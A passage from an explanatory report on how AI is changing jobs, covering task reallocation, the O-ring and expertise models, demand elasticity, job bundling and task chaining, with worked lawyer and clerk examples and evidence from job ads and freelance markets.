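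In the real data, reallocation accounted for 52 percent of the decline in exposure from the third quarter of 2023 onward, redesign for 39.5 percent and the interaction for 8.5 percent. Reallocation accounted for 70.8 percent of the decline for senior posts, while reallocation and redesign contributed almost equally for intermediate posts. The decline for junior posts had a broader mix of sources than for senior ones, including a meaningful contribution from the interaction. Employers therefore seem to have changed senior hiring mainly by changing which posts they advertised, and junior hiring by changing both which posts they advertised and the work in them.

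This is only moderate evidence that AI is changing the tasks within jobs. The percentages are shares of the decline in exposure, so they don't measure its size. Average exposure also stopped rising in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and partly recovered after 2023 while AI use was still spreading. Something other than AI, such as the general state of hiring, probably explains some of the change.

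Employers may also rewrite a job advertisement without changing the job. A company might stop listing "drafts routine correspondence" because it now takes that task for granted, or because somebody used AI to shorten the text. Even if the change is real, it shows what the company wants from new hires, and its current staff may still be working much as before.

### What happens to the time AI saves

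When AI takes over part of a job, the worker can produce more, spend the time on other tasks, or work less. New tasks may also appear, which a survey based on O\*NET's existing task list would miss. Some of the most detailed evidence on new tasks comes from Anthropic, which is a very atypical employer but may show what heavy use of agents leads to.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents were working interactively for six hours for every hour employees worked. Anthropic produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Individual employees also produced more as they adopted new AI tools, so the increase didn't come only from hiring better people. But employees may adopt a new tool when they have a big project to finish, which would make the tool's effect look larger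 than it is.

Employees also took on new work. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half their working week, so they monitor the results and build tools that show what the agents are doing. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work". *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. The median employee also spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier, but growing companies tend to have more meetings anyway, so it's unclear how much of the increase is due to AI.

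Meta-work looks like one of the new tasks that, in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, increase demand for people. That demand will last only while people do meta-work better than machines, and an agent that can write code can probably learn to monitor other agents too. Hiring managers at Anthropic now emphasize autonomy and judgment more and technical expertise less, which suggests that they expect people to keep directing the work, but not necessarily as specialists.

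Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing roles around it. Anthropic's customers are not a random sample of employers, and people may be reluctant to tell a supplier about layoffs. But if the interviewees' account is right, some of the time AI saves goes to work that a new employee would otherwise have done.

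## What happens to a worker when part of the job is automated?

When AI automates part of a job, the worker may become more productive, end up with an easier job that pays less, or have no job. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the first outcome in May 2026. He said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone does the other 10 percent, which expands to fill the working day and makes people about ten times as productive. The outcome depends on which work remains, who else can do it and how much more of it customers want.

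On stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, Amodei credited the argument to the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes his remarks as a change of tone, since he had repeatedly said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. But Amodei also said that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "big disruption". He added that companies can choose to do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs.

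Automating nine-tenths of a job makes a worker at most ten times as productive. If AI instantly does that share of a 40-hour job, the rest still takes the worker 4 hours. If checking the AI's work takes another 4 hours, the worker is only five times as productive. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks when automating nine-tenths of a job makes the remaining tenth a better job, and when it just leaves a smaller one. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents might give better advice at a lower price and attract more clients. Or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers. Gans thinks exposure scores can't predict which will happen, because they count the tasks AI could do and ignore how the remaining tasks change.

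### How automating some tasks can make the rest more valuable

The best argument for Amodei's optimistic version comes from the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer named in 1993 after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It describes production in which one bad step ruins the whole product. Autor applied the idea to automation in 2015, arguing that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022). Gans and Goldfarb turned this into a model of a single job in *O-Ring Automation* (2026).

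Imas goes through the equations in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* A job has $n$ tasks, and the worker divides $h$ hours equally among them. The quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, $a$. Output is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together:

$$\left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^n$$

If machines take over $k$ of the tasks and do each with quality $\theta$, the worker has more time for the rest, and output becomes

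$$\theta^k\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

Suppose a lawyer spends 40 hours a week on four tasks, 10 hours on each, and does each with a quality of 1. Output is the product of the four qualities, so it is also 1. A machine then takes over one task and does it as well as the lawyer did. The lawyer now has 13.3 hours for each of the other three tasks, so their quality rises to 1.33 and output rises to 1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33, or about 2.37.

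| Tasks automated | Quality of each remaining task | Output if $\theta$ = 1 | Output added by one more hour of the lawyer's time ($\theta$ = 1) | Output if $\theta$ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.37 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | none left | 1 | 0 | 0.06 |

With two tasks automated, an hour of the lawyer's time adds twice as much as before, so the employer could afford to pay more for it. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. It can make even a mediocre machine worth using. A machine half as good as the lawyer still raises output when it does one task, because the lawyer does the other three better. As long as some tasks remain, automation raises output if

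$$\theta > \frac{ah}{n}\left(\frac{n-k}{n}\right)^{(n-k)/k}$$

For one task out of four, this means the machine has to be at least 42 percent as good as the lawyer originally was.

Automating one task can also make it more worthwhile to automate another. If $\theta$ is 1, the first machine adds 1.37 to output and the second adds 1.63. If each machine costs as much as 1.45 units of output, buying one would lose money but buying both would make a profit, so the employer buys both or neither. A small drop in the price of the machines can therefore change a job suddenly. In a model where AI can take over several consecutive steps at once, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) also find that steady improvements in AI can bring uneven productivity gains.

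A field experiment with supermarket cashiers gives some support to the idea that people do better when they have less to attend to. Cashiers usually scan goods and collect payment, and those who scanned faster took longer to collect payment. Gong and Png (2022), in *Automation Enables Specialization*, report that automating payment led cashiers to put more effort into scanning. Scanning groceries is very different from giving legal advice, though, and faster scanning isn't necessarily better work. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022), in *The Remainder Effect*, argue more generally that automation raises the return to skill in the remaining tasks, at all skill levels.

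### When the worker loses

The O-ring result no longer protects the worker once machines can do the last task. In the example, automating the fourth task cuts output from 4 to 1, because the lawyer spent all 40 hours on that task and did it very well. The employer may still automate it to save the lawyer's pay, which makes sense if that pay is more than the value of the lost output plus the cost of the fourth machine.

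Imas argues that employers have a particularly strong incentive to automate jobs with few tasks. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. If that task is the only one left in a job, the employer saves the whole wage, but if it is one of twenty, the employer still needs someone for the other nineteen. Imas therefore worries more about the roughly 3 million Americans who drive trucks than about management consultants, whose work combines seven or eight tasks that depend on one another. Exposure scores usually rank consultants as more exposed than truck drivers.

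A reader replied to Imas that jobs with many tasks may be safe only for a time. As other companies' tools gradually cover more of the tasks, the worker becomes more valuable, until an employer has just one task left to automate. Gans adds that workers may lose bargaining power before that point. Once an employer can credibly threaten to automate the whole job, the worker's pay may not keep up with their contribution.

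The result also depends on extra time improving the work. In the model, four times as many hours produce four times the quality, which is unlikely for most legal work. If quality grows only with the square root of time, automating two of the four tasks (at $\theta$ = 1) raises output to 2 rather than 4. If extra time doesn't improve quality, output stays at 1 and the lawyer has 20 spare hours a week, which the employer may stop paying for.

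For many tasks, quality doesn't multiply in this way. If a lawyer reviews one contract badly, the next contract is no worse for it. The model better fits the steps within one piece of work, such as drafting, negotiating and closing a deal, where a mistake in any step can ruin the deal.

The numbers also depend on how finely one divides the job. If someone describes the lawyer's week as eight tasks instead of four, automating half of it raises output to 16 rather than 4, even though the work is the same. So the model gives good reason to expect partial automation to help some workers, but it doesn't reliably predict how much.

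### Two kinds of clerk

The O-ring model treats all of a worker's tasks as equally difficult. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) focus on differences in difficulty, because the hardest task in a job determines who can do the job. Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine work was taken over by computers. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and kept the counting, stocking and weighing.

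| Occupation | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |

Between 1980 and 2018, after adjusting for inflation, accounting clerks' hourly pay rose 39 percent and inventory clerks' fell 13 percent. Over the same period, the number of accounting clerks fell 32 percent, while the number of inventory clerks rose 175 percent. Multiplying hourly pay by the number of workers gives a rough estimate of each group's total earnings, which fell about 5 percent for accounting clerks and more than doubled for inventory clerks.

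The model behind this has three main assumptions:

- Workers can do any task up to their own level of expertise and none above it.
- Everyone in an occupation has to do all of its tasks that machines don't do.
- Every occupation includes some simple tasks that anyone can do and that machines can't.

Suppose expertise runs from 0 to 1, with workers spread evenly along the scale, and an occupation's hardest task is at 0.6, so only 40 percent of workers are qualified. Machines then take over tasks from the bottom of the scale upward. Until they reach 0.6, they make the job more productive while the same 40 percent remain qualified, so pay rises. When they reach 0.6, only the simple tasks are left. Everyone can now do the job, so pay drops abruptly and more people enter.

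As in the O-ring model, a worker's pay can therefore rise for a long time before it falls. But here the job survives, because it always includes work that machines can't do.

The order in which machines take over tasks can also affect how an occupation changes. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson describe how Amazon's inventory systems took over much of the thinking in warehouse jobs. Amazon now plans to automate much of the physical work too, which could reduce the number of jobs but make the remaining ones more technical and better paid.

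The changes in clerks' employment are quite consistent with the theory but don't prove it. Easier entry isn't the only possible reason the number of inventory clerks nearly tripled, since the growth of online shopping also meant that warehouses needed more people. In the formal model, employment in an occupation that becomes more expert falls only relative to other occupations, but the number of accounting clerks fell outright. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that this could also plausibly have happened because clerks became more productive and employers didn't want enough extra bookkeeping to keep them all employed.

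### Testing the model on 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson also tested the model on 303 US occupations. For each occupation, they used embeddings to compare the meanings of the tasks the Labor Department listed in 1977 with those in O\*NET in 2018. They counted 1977 tasks with no close match in 2018 as removed, and 2018 tasks with no close match in 1977 as added. File clerks, for example, stopped operating keypunches and started entering data into computer systems.

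The study measured the expertise in a task by the words in its description. Words that are rare in ordinary reading and belong mostly to one subject, such as "elasticity" in economics, suggest specialist knowledge. The word frequencies came from a guide based on 60,000 samples of text, in which "luminance" is almost a thousand times rarer than "color".

This measure is crude. "Mop" is also a rare word, so Autor and Thompson adjusted the scores using a list of words that fourth graders know. Executives score too low because their tasks have vague descriptions such as "improve efficiency". Even so, the scores alone account for 32 percent of the differences in average pay between occupations in 1980 and 49 percent in 2018.

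An occupation's expertise is the average over its tasks. If three tasks score 1, 1 and 4, the average is 2. Removing one of the simple tasks raises it to 2.5, and removing the expert task lowers it to 1. Autor and Thompson then estimated how such changes related to pay and employment from 1980 to 2018, while accounting for changes in the number of tasks and for broad occupation groups:

| Change over a decade | Pay | Employment |
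| --- | --- | --- |
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | about 1.8% higher | about 5% lower |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | about 3.3% higher | about 14% higher |

The effect of automation on employment depends on how many tasks an occupation loses and which ones. Losing tasks tends to reduce employment, but losing expert tasks also opens the job to more people, which tends to increase employment.

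These relationships are unlikely to be due to chance, but changes in expertise explain only about 4 percent of the variation in pay growth that the other factors leave unexplained. The results also describe occupations rather than individual workers, so a clerk who stays in the job may fare better or worse than the average. An occupation's average pay can fall because employers pay the same workers less or because less skilled workers join it, and Autor and Thompson couldn't confidently separate the two.

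To get closer to cause and effect, they calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks from 1977 and nothing else. Relative to other occupations, pay rose where the calculation predicted an increase in expertise and fell where it predicted a decrease. This is fairly good evidence for the half of the model about pay.

The evidence on employment is weaker. In the same test, predicted gains in expertise had no clear relationship with employment across all 300 usable occupations. A strong negative relationship appears only after Autor and Thompson drop four occupations in which employment collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. The test also leaves out typists, mail carriers and bank tellers because all of their 1977 tasks were routine, leaving no tasks to average.

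Leaving out these cases is reasonable for testing a model in which every job keeps some human work. But cases like the telephone operators are what worry people about AI. The model is more useful for predicting what happens to an occupation that survives than for predicting whether an occupation will survive.

### How much more customers buy

Even if a worker's remaining tasks become more valuable, the number of workers also depends on demand. Suppose AI cuts the labor needed for each unit of a service to a tenth, and the price falls to a tenth as well. Economists describe customers' response with the price elasticity of demand, $e$, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Sales then rise by a factor of $10^e$, and each sale needs a tenth of the labor, so employment changes by a factor of

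$$\frac{10^e}{10} = 10^{\,e-1}$$

If $e$ is 1, the extra sales exactly make up for the labor saved. Amodei's remark holds for everyone in the occupation only if $e$ is at least 1, because if workers become ten times as productive, sales must also grow tenfold to keep them all busy.

This calculation assumes that labor is the only cost, AI is free, wages stay the same and competition forces sellers to pass on all the savings. It also assumes that customers respond to the last price cut as strongly as to the first, which is unlikely when the price falls by 90 percent. A family that buys a will when the price halves has little reason to buy another when it falls further.

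Labor is rarely the only cost. If it makes up half of the price and the other half stays the same, a 90 percent cut in labor reduces the price only to 55 percent of what it was. Employment then changes by a factor of $0.1 \times 0.55^{-e}$, which is much worse for workers:

| Elasticity ($e$) | Employment if the price falls to 10% | Employment if the price falls to 55% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.32 times as high | 0.13 times as high |
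| 1 | unchanged | 0.18 times as high |
| 1.5 | 3.2 times as high | 0.25 times as high |

In the second case, $e$ would have to be about 3.9 to keep employment steady. The same problem arises if sellers keep part of the savings as profit, or if AI is expensive. If sellers don't cut prices at all, customers have no reason to buy more unless the service gets better.

Better quality, as in the O-ring model, could reduce the job losses. If lawyers use their extra time to give better advice, more people may want a lawyer at any given price. Suppose this doubles demand. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the full price cut, employment would fall to 63% of its old level instead of 32%. Better service may therefore not be enough to prevent large job losses where customers respond weakly to price.

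Amodei's caveat about speed also applies here, because customers need time to find new uses for a cheaper service and employers need time to expand. If $e$ is 0.5 at first and 1.5 after some years, employment falls by about two-thirds before it rises to more than three times its original level. By the time it recovers, some of the workers who lost their jobs will have found other work, retired or lost their skills. Lichtenberg points out that growth in demand for legal services could also benefit partners at large firms while first-year associates lose their document review work.

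Autor and Thompson's expertise model doesn't cover weak demand, because it assumes an elasticity of substitution above 1 between occupations. They assume this to show that automation can lower experts' pay even when demand is strong. An occupation could do worse than the model predicts if people want only a limited amount of what it sells.

Even when demand keeps everyone employed, the work may change. Gans describes a software engineer who uses AI to spend less time on documentation and routine debugging, and uses the saved time to improve a tool they enjoy working on. Payroll records may not show this change. In other jobs, people may work longer hours because of deadlines or pressure from managers, and those hours may not appear in the records either.

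### When routine work goes to non-specialists

For the lawyer with the ten contracts, having a marketer take over eight of them is much like having them automated. The lawyer has 16 more hours a week, and $\theta$ becomes the quality of the marketer's AI-assisted reviews. Whether the focus mechanism helps depends on what the lawyer does with those hours. Reviewing one contract better doesn't improve the others, so the company gains little if the lawyer spends ten hours on a contract that needed two. It gains more if the lawyer spends the extra time on a difficult negotiation that had been rushed.

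In the expertise model, the effect of automating routine review depends on whether it was the hard or the easy part of the job. It was probably the easy part of a senior lawyer's job, so the remaining work requires more expertise and pay should rise. A junior lawyer who did little else loses the most expert part of the job, and pay should fall.

Autor and Thompson expect a similar split among software engineers, because AI writes the routine code that senior engineers see as a chore and junior engineers see as their main skill. They also think doctors' pay might fall if AI lets nurse practitioners make complex diagnoses, since diagnosis is some of the most expert work doctors do.

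The model doesn't fit task crossover perfectly, though. In the model, workers do every remaining task in their occupation, whereas the marketer takes the easy contracts and leaves the difficult ones to the lawyer. The lawyer's expertise still keeps the marketer from taking over the whole job, but the lawyer can lose the hours spent on easy contracts.

The marketer may not get a raise either. Pay tended to rise in occupations that added expert tasks between 1977 and 2018. But if AI lets almost anyone review a routine contract, the task no longer requires scarce expertise, and the marketer may simply have more work.

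Demand also has to grow faster to keep a specialist busy when the work goes to another person instead of a free machine. The lawyer's time per contract falls from 2 hours to an average of 0.4, which is a fifth. But the company still pays for the marketer's time and the AI tool, so suppose the total cost of a review falls only to two-fifths. The lawyer's hours on reviews then change by a factor of

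$$0.2 \times 2.5^{\,e}$$

At an elasticity of 1 they halve, and at about 1.8 they stay the same. A company is unlikely to respond that strongly, because it signs contracts when it has business to do, and cheaper reviews don't create many new suppliers or customers. A law firm that sells reviews to small businesses has a better chance of seeing demand grow that much, since many of its potential clients sign contracts that no lawyer has read.

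## When do employers split jobs up or merge them?

Even if AI can do one of a worker's tasks, the employer may not be able to separate that task from the rest of the job. The O-ring and expertise models explain little of this, because they take the set of tasks as given and describe what happens when machines take over some of them. Employers can also redesign the job, either by moving a task to a machine or a colleague and leaving the worker with a narrower job, or by combining what remains of two jobs into one. Economists have good theories about when each would happen, but much less evidence about what employers have done.

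### Weak and strong bundles

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job as a bundle of two tasks, one of which AI can do. If the tasks are cheap to separate, the bundle is weak, and AI does its task alone while the worker keeps a narrower job. If they are expensive to separate, the bundle is strong. AI then helps with its task, but one person still provides the whole service and keeps a larger share of what customers pay.

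In the model, even when a job is a weak bundle, AI starts to replace workers only once customers no longer respond strongly to lower prices.

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, describes three things that make a job expensive to split in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*:

- **Unpredictable demand.** A customer may call about a simple bug and turn out to have a serious problem with their account. At a Chinese customer service company that had used a specialized AI model for two years, a senior manager said that separating routine work from delicate work would require too much switching between AI and people.
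- **Tasks that improve each other.** A radiologist who has talked to the patient and read the clinical record interprets the scan better than one who sees only the image.
- **Shared responsibility.** If AI drafts a document, a person signs it and something goes wrong, it is hard to say whose fault it was. Banks, regulators and clients want a person they can hold responsible.

In the ten-contract example, how much work the marketer can take over depends largely on whether anyone can recognize a routine contract before a lawyer has read it. If the unusual clauses are obvious, the marketer can take the eight easy contracts. If finding them takes a careful legal reading, the lawyer has to read all ten, which leaves little for the marketer to do.

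Travel agents are Garicano's example of a weak bundle. Customers could easily book flights and hotels online themselves, and employment of travel agents has fallen more than 60 percent from its dot-com peak. Many of those who stayed moved to planning expensive, personalized trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Garicano concludes that automation left the remaining agents with the valuable part of the job, though average earnings would also have risen if the lowest-paid agents had left.

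Accountants are his example of a strong bundle. They apply tax law to a client's circumstances, sign audits and carry the legal risk. In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated a 94 percent probability that accountants and auditors would be automated. The US still has 1.6 million of them, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5 percent growth through 2034. The bureau projects a 6 percent decline for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks, who mainly record and reconcile transactions.

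Researchers would do better to measure how hard various jobs are to split before seeing which ones shrink, because it is easy to call a bundle strong once the occupation has survived. In a July 2026 talk, Luis Garicano acknowledged that there is little good research on which bundles will last (Markus' Academy, *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs*, 2026).

### Garicano's reply to forecasts of rapid job loss

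Garicano uses the theory to argue that automating many of a job's tasks need not eliminate the job, because employers buy bundles of tasks. He is responding to two forecasts, and accepts their view of the technology for the sake of argument. Amodei said that AI would eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Suleyman said that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers within 12 to 18 months.

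Garicano adds that companies need people with authority. A construction contract may set a deadline without saying what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Someone has to decide, and the others are more likely to accept the decision if that person can be sued or fired over it. Garicano thinks AI could in principle acquire this authority, but the courts, licences and registries that support human managers took centuries to build.

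Garicano's argument works better against Suleyman's forecast than Amodei's. Suleyman's forecast was about tasks, and Garicano can accept much of it. But Amodei was talking about entry-level jobs, whose holders rarely sign audits or settle disputes between departments, and Garicano himself says the disruption to junior careers is real. Even if a company needs people with authority, it may not need many, since one manager could be responsible for the work of many AI agents.

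### What happens as splitting gets cheaper

AI may also weaken strong bundles. In his July talk, Garicano said that the real threat to workers is unbundling. As the cost of coordination falls, AI can take over more of a job's tasks until little of the job remains. Pay then falls, as it did for Autor and Thompson's inventory clerks, but here the job loses its expert tasks because they have become easier to separate from the others.

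The customer service company could split up the job even if its customers' needs stayed the same. If AI learned to recognize when a call had become delicate and gave a human agent a good summary, switching between AI and the agent would be much easier. The company could then let AI handle the routine part of the work.

Coy reports in *May Your Job Be Messy* that Garicano also limits his argument by saying an unpredictable job is protected only if it is hard. Visitors to a front desk all want different things, for example, but few of their requests are difficult, so a kiosk might replace the receptionist. Garicano still expects jobs made up of clean, easily checked tasks to remain a few percent of all jobs. He is assuming that most other jobs will remain expensive to split.

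### Why AI might do a step that a person does better

The steps before and after a task can also affect whether an employer gives it to AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and then check the result. If AI does several steps in a row, the worker checks only the last one. Having AI do more steps in a row reduces the number of checks but makes it more likely that something goes wrong.

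If AI does steps $\ell$ to $r$ as one chain, the worker's expected time is

$$\frac{t_r}{q_\ell \times \cdots \times q_r}$$

where $t_r$ is the time needed to instruct the AI and check the final step, and each $q$ is the probability that AI gets that step right. If the result is wrong, the AI tries again.

Suppose a lawyer has to write a memo about a supplier's old contracts. The times and success rates below come from an example by Demirer and colleagues, which doesn't specify the kind of work:

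| Step | Time by hand | Time per AI attempt, including check | AI's success rate | Expected time with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extract the terms | 25 minutes | 25 minutes | 95% | 26.3 minutes |
| Judge which terms are risky | 6 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 30% | 11.7 minutes |
| Write the memo | 8 minutes | 4 minutes | 90% | 4.4 minutes |

If we consider each step separately, the lawyer should do the first two by hand and let AI write the memo, which takes 35.4 minutes in total. But if AI does all three steps, the lawyer only has to check the memo. AI gets all three right 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 25.7 percent of the time, so it needs 3.9 attempts on average, and the lawyer spends 15.6 minutes.

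The lawyer judges risk almost twice as fast as AI, but letting AI do this step saves time overall, because handing the work back to a person midway would take longer than dealing with AI's mistakes. If the lawyer judged risk by hand, someone would first have to extract the terms or check AI's extraction, and either takes at least 25 minutes.

That conclusion assumes that a four-minute check of the memo would reveal any mistake in the earlier steps, even though checking the extraction alone takes 25 minutes. About three in four memos would be wrong, and some of them would probably look fine. If a proper check took more than about 9 minutes, the full chain would be slower than the original arrangement. The model also assumes that each attempt is independent, but an AI that misjudges a clause because it doesn't know the company's plans will probably misjudge it again. Demirer and colleagues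 point out that longer chains can still be worthwhile when they need more checking, as long as the extra checking takes less time than the work it replaces.

### Three tests of the chaining model

Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chaining in two sets of data. For the first, they combined O\*NET's tasks with Anthropic's records of which tasks people do with Claude. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so they used a language model to put each occupation's tasks in order. The second set contained 525 groups of business activities, such as procurement, that practitioners had already put in order. Demirer and colleagues matched these activities to similar O\*NET tasks to estimate where people use AI.

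The first test was whether AI-assisted steps occur next to each other. Runs of these steps averaged 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages were higher than in a thousand random rearrangements of the data. But with an average of 1.45, more than half of the runs must have been a single step, so long chains were rare.

The second test compared similar tasks in different occupations. People were about 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the task just before or after. Using AI for a task two places away made no clear difference. The business processes included too few suitable cases to repeat this test.

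The third test was whether people use AI less when the steps that suit it are scattered. In one of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If they alternate, the fastest choice is to do everything by hand, which takes 28 units of time. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to 24.2. In the business processes, people used AI less when the suitable steps were more scattered, even after accounting for how many steps AI could do. A one-standard-deviation increase in scatter went with a 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviation decrease in the share of steps done with AI. Across occupations, the relationship was not detectable.

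These results are consistent with chaining but don't show that anyone chained tasks. Anthropic's records combine many users, so two neighboring tasks can both count as AI-assisted even if different people did them in separate conversations. Neighboring tasks also tend to be alike, so someone who uses AI to draft a report may well use it to edit the report too, while still checking the work after each step. Demirer and colleagues describe their findings as associations. They didn't test whether employers had changed the boundaries of jobs, because they think too little time has passed.

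### Narrower or broader jobs

According to Demirer and colleagues, an employer's long-run choice between broad and narrow jobs depends on two costs. A broad job requires a worker with many skills, and the employer pays for all of them even while the worker uses only one. Narrow jobs avoid this, but workers spend time handing work to each other. For example, a university pays a professor's full wage for wiping the board because bringing in someone cheaper mid-lecture would cost more.

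Suppose a product requires tasks A, B and C, which take 1, 2 and 2 hours. The skills they require add 3, 1 and 2 units to a worker's hourly wage. Handing over the work takes 3 hours after A and half an hour after B. If one person does A and B, that person earns 3 + 1 = 4 an hour for 3.5 hours, including the handover after B, or 14 in total. A second person does C and earns 2 an hour for 2 hours, or 4 in total, so the product costs 18.

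The first column of results uses Demirer and colleagues' numbers, and the other two add possible effects of AI:

| Division of work | Cost without AI | Cost if AI cuts the skill A requires from 3 to 1 | Cost if AI halves the time B takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three workers | 18.5 | **10.5** | 17.5 |
| One for A and B, one for C | **18** | 11 | **14** |
| One for A, one for B and C | 24 | 16 | 21 |
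| One for everything | 30 | 20 | 24 |

Without AI, having one person do both A and B is slightly cheaper than splitting them. If AI reduces the skill needed for A, a lower-paid worker does the long handover after A, so three narrow jobs become the cheapest option. If AI makes B faster instead, combining A and B saves much more than before. AI can also shorten handovers, for example by summarizing what the last person did, which favors narrower jobs. Demirer and colleagues therefore don't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

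*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) gives more specific conditions. In its model, a job's most expert task determines its wage, and splitting a job means the next worker has to reconstruct what the last one did. Automation splits a job if the machine has a standard interface, so that work can pass in and out without much explanation. Payroll software is probably close to this. But if using the machine requires knowledge of the situation, the worker who has that knowledge may take on more tasks. For example, an AI tool that drafts a negotiating position is most useful to someone who already knows what the company wants.

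Gans imagines a hospital where AI starts to read radiology images. The hospital could merge talking to other doctors and overseeing the AI into one broad job, or split the work between a senior clinician who does the consulting and a specialist who monitors the AI. Existing radiologists would need different skills in each case, and a study that assumed their job had stayed the same could misjudge how AI affected them.

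In Gans's model, a strong bundle can also preserve the most expert job while eliminating a less expert one. For example, a senior lawyer might use AI to do reviews that used to go to a junior colleague, because instructing the AI requires knowledge of the client. The senior lawyer's job would then become broader, and the junior's might disappear.

### The case for more generalists

In Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, the economics writer Noah Smith predicts that companies will hire more generalists where jobs are weakly bundled. AI's strengths and weaknesses keep changing, so employers won't know which tasks to hire for, and Smith expects them to prefer people who can move between tasks and fix whatever AI gets wrong. In 2025, for example, a company could judge software engineers by how well they wrote code, but by 2026 it had to judge them more by how well they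 checked and maintained AI's code. Smith thinks specialists will remain in strongly bundled jobs, and that many other people will run small businesses with the help of AI.

Smith's model of a generalist is the Japanese "salaryman", whom a company might move from human resources to accounting and then to product design. Such workers know their company and colleagues well, but much of that knowledge is of little use elsewhere. Smith sees a hint of a shift toward generalists in the US, where workers are staying in their jobs and companies are doing little hiring or firing. A weak job market could produce the same pattern without any such shift.

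Smith's argument is most convincing for work where mistakes are easy to notice and fix. In other work, a generalist may miss them, as many people did when using a data science agent in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Smith quotes another writer who says generalists should defer to specialists when the stakes are high, so companies would still need some specialists. He also says moving people between departments may have contributed to Japan's low white-collar productivity. AI would have to make generalists considerably more valuable to make up for that.

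Gans's conditions suggest that whether employers split or merge jobs will vary between companies. A company whose AI tools need a lot of background knowledge may want to broaden jobs. One with standard tools and easy handovers has less reason to, even if AI keeps changing.

### Evidence that roles are merging

Some of the best measurements come from freelance work. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compares AI-related job posts with others. It counts a post as AI-related if it asks for AI skills, requires AI tools or involves improving AI's output.

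AI-related posts listed slightly more tasks on average than other posts, 3.35 compared with 3.19. The difference came from posts with three or four tasks, with no increase in posts with five or more. AI-related posts also combined tasks in less familiar ways. In these posts, 8.4 percent of task pairs had appeared in fewer than 200 posts before generative AI, compared with 2.4 percent in other posts. Nearly all of these uncommon pairs joined two tasks that had each been fairly common on their own.

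The projects were larger too. In similar categories of work, fixed-price AI-related posts had budgets about 52 percent higher. For hourly work, the posted rate was only about 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers worked about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. So clients seem to be buying more work per project at almost the same hourly price.

This is decent evidence that AI-related projects combine work in new ways, but not that AI has made ordinary jobs broader. Few clients used to want a chatbot built into an app. The most common type of unusual pair joined an AI task to a traditional one, and Chin and colleagues warn against concluding that AI has caused traditional tasks to be recombined with each other. Freelance projects also differ from jobs, because a client can buy a broad project once without changing what any employee does.

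Job advertisements are closer to ordinary employment. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job ads, identifies pairs of tasks that increasingly appear in the same ad. The twelve fastest-emerging pairs between late 2023 and early 2026 combined technical work, such as fixing software or operating equipment, with coordination, documentation or compliance. Technical staff may be taking on administrative work that AI has made easier. But some pairs would rank as the fastest-emerging even if the average job were no broader than before, and the study presents the pattern as purely descriptive.

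The evidence that designers and product managers are taking over some coding comes mostly from interviews. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents* (2026), one participant said that "everyone is basically a full-stack engineer" now, meaning someone who works on every part of the software. Another described product managers building a demo before they write the requirements. The participants build AI agents for software engineering, so they are probably well ahead of most companies. Some of the merging they described was between research and engineering, which their field encourages.

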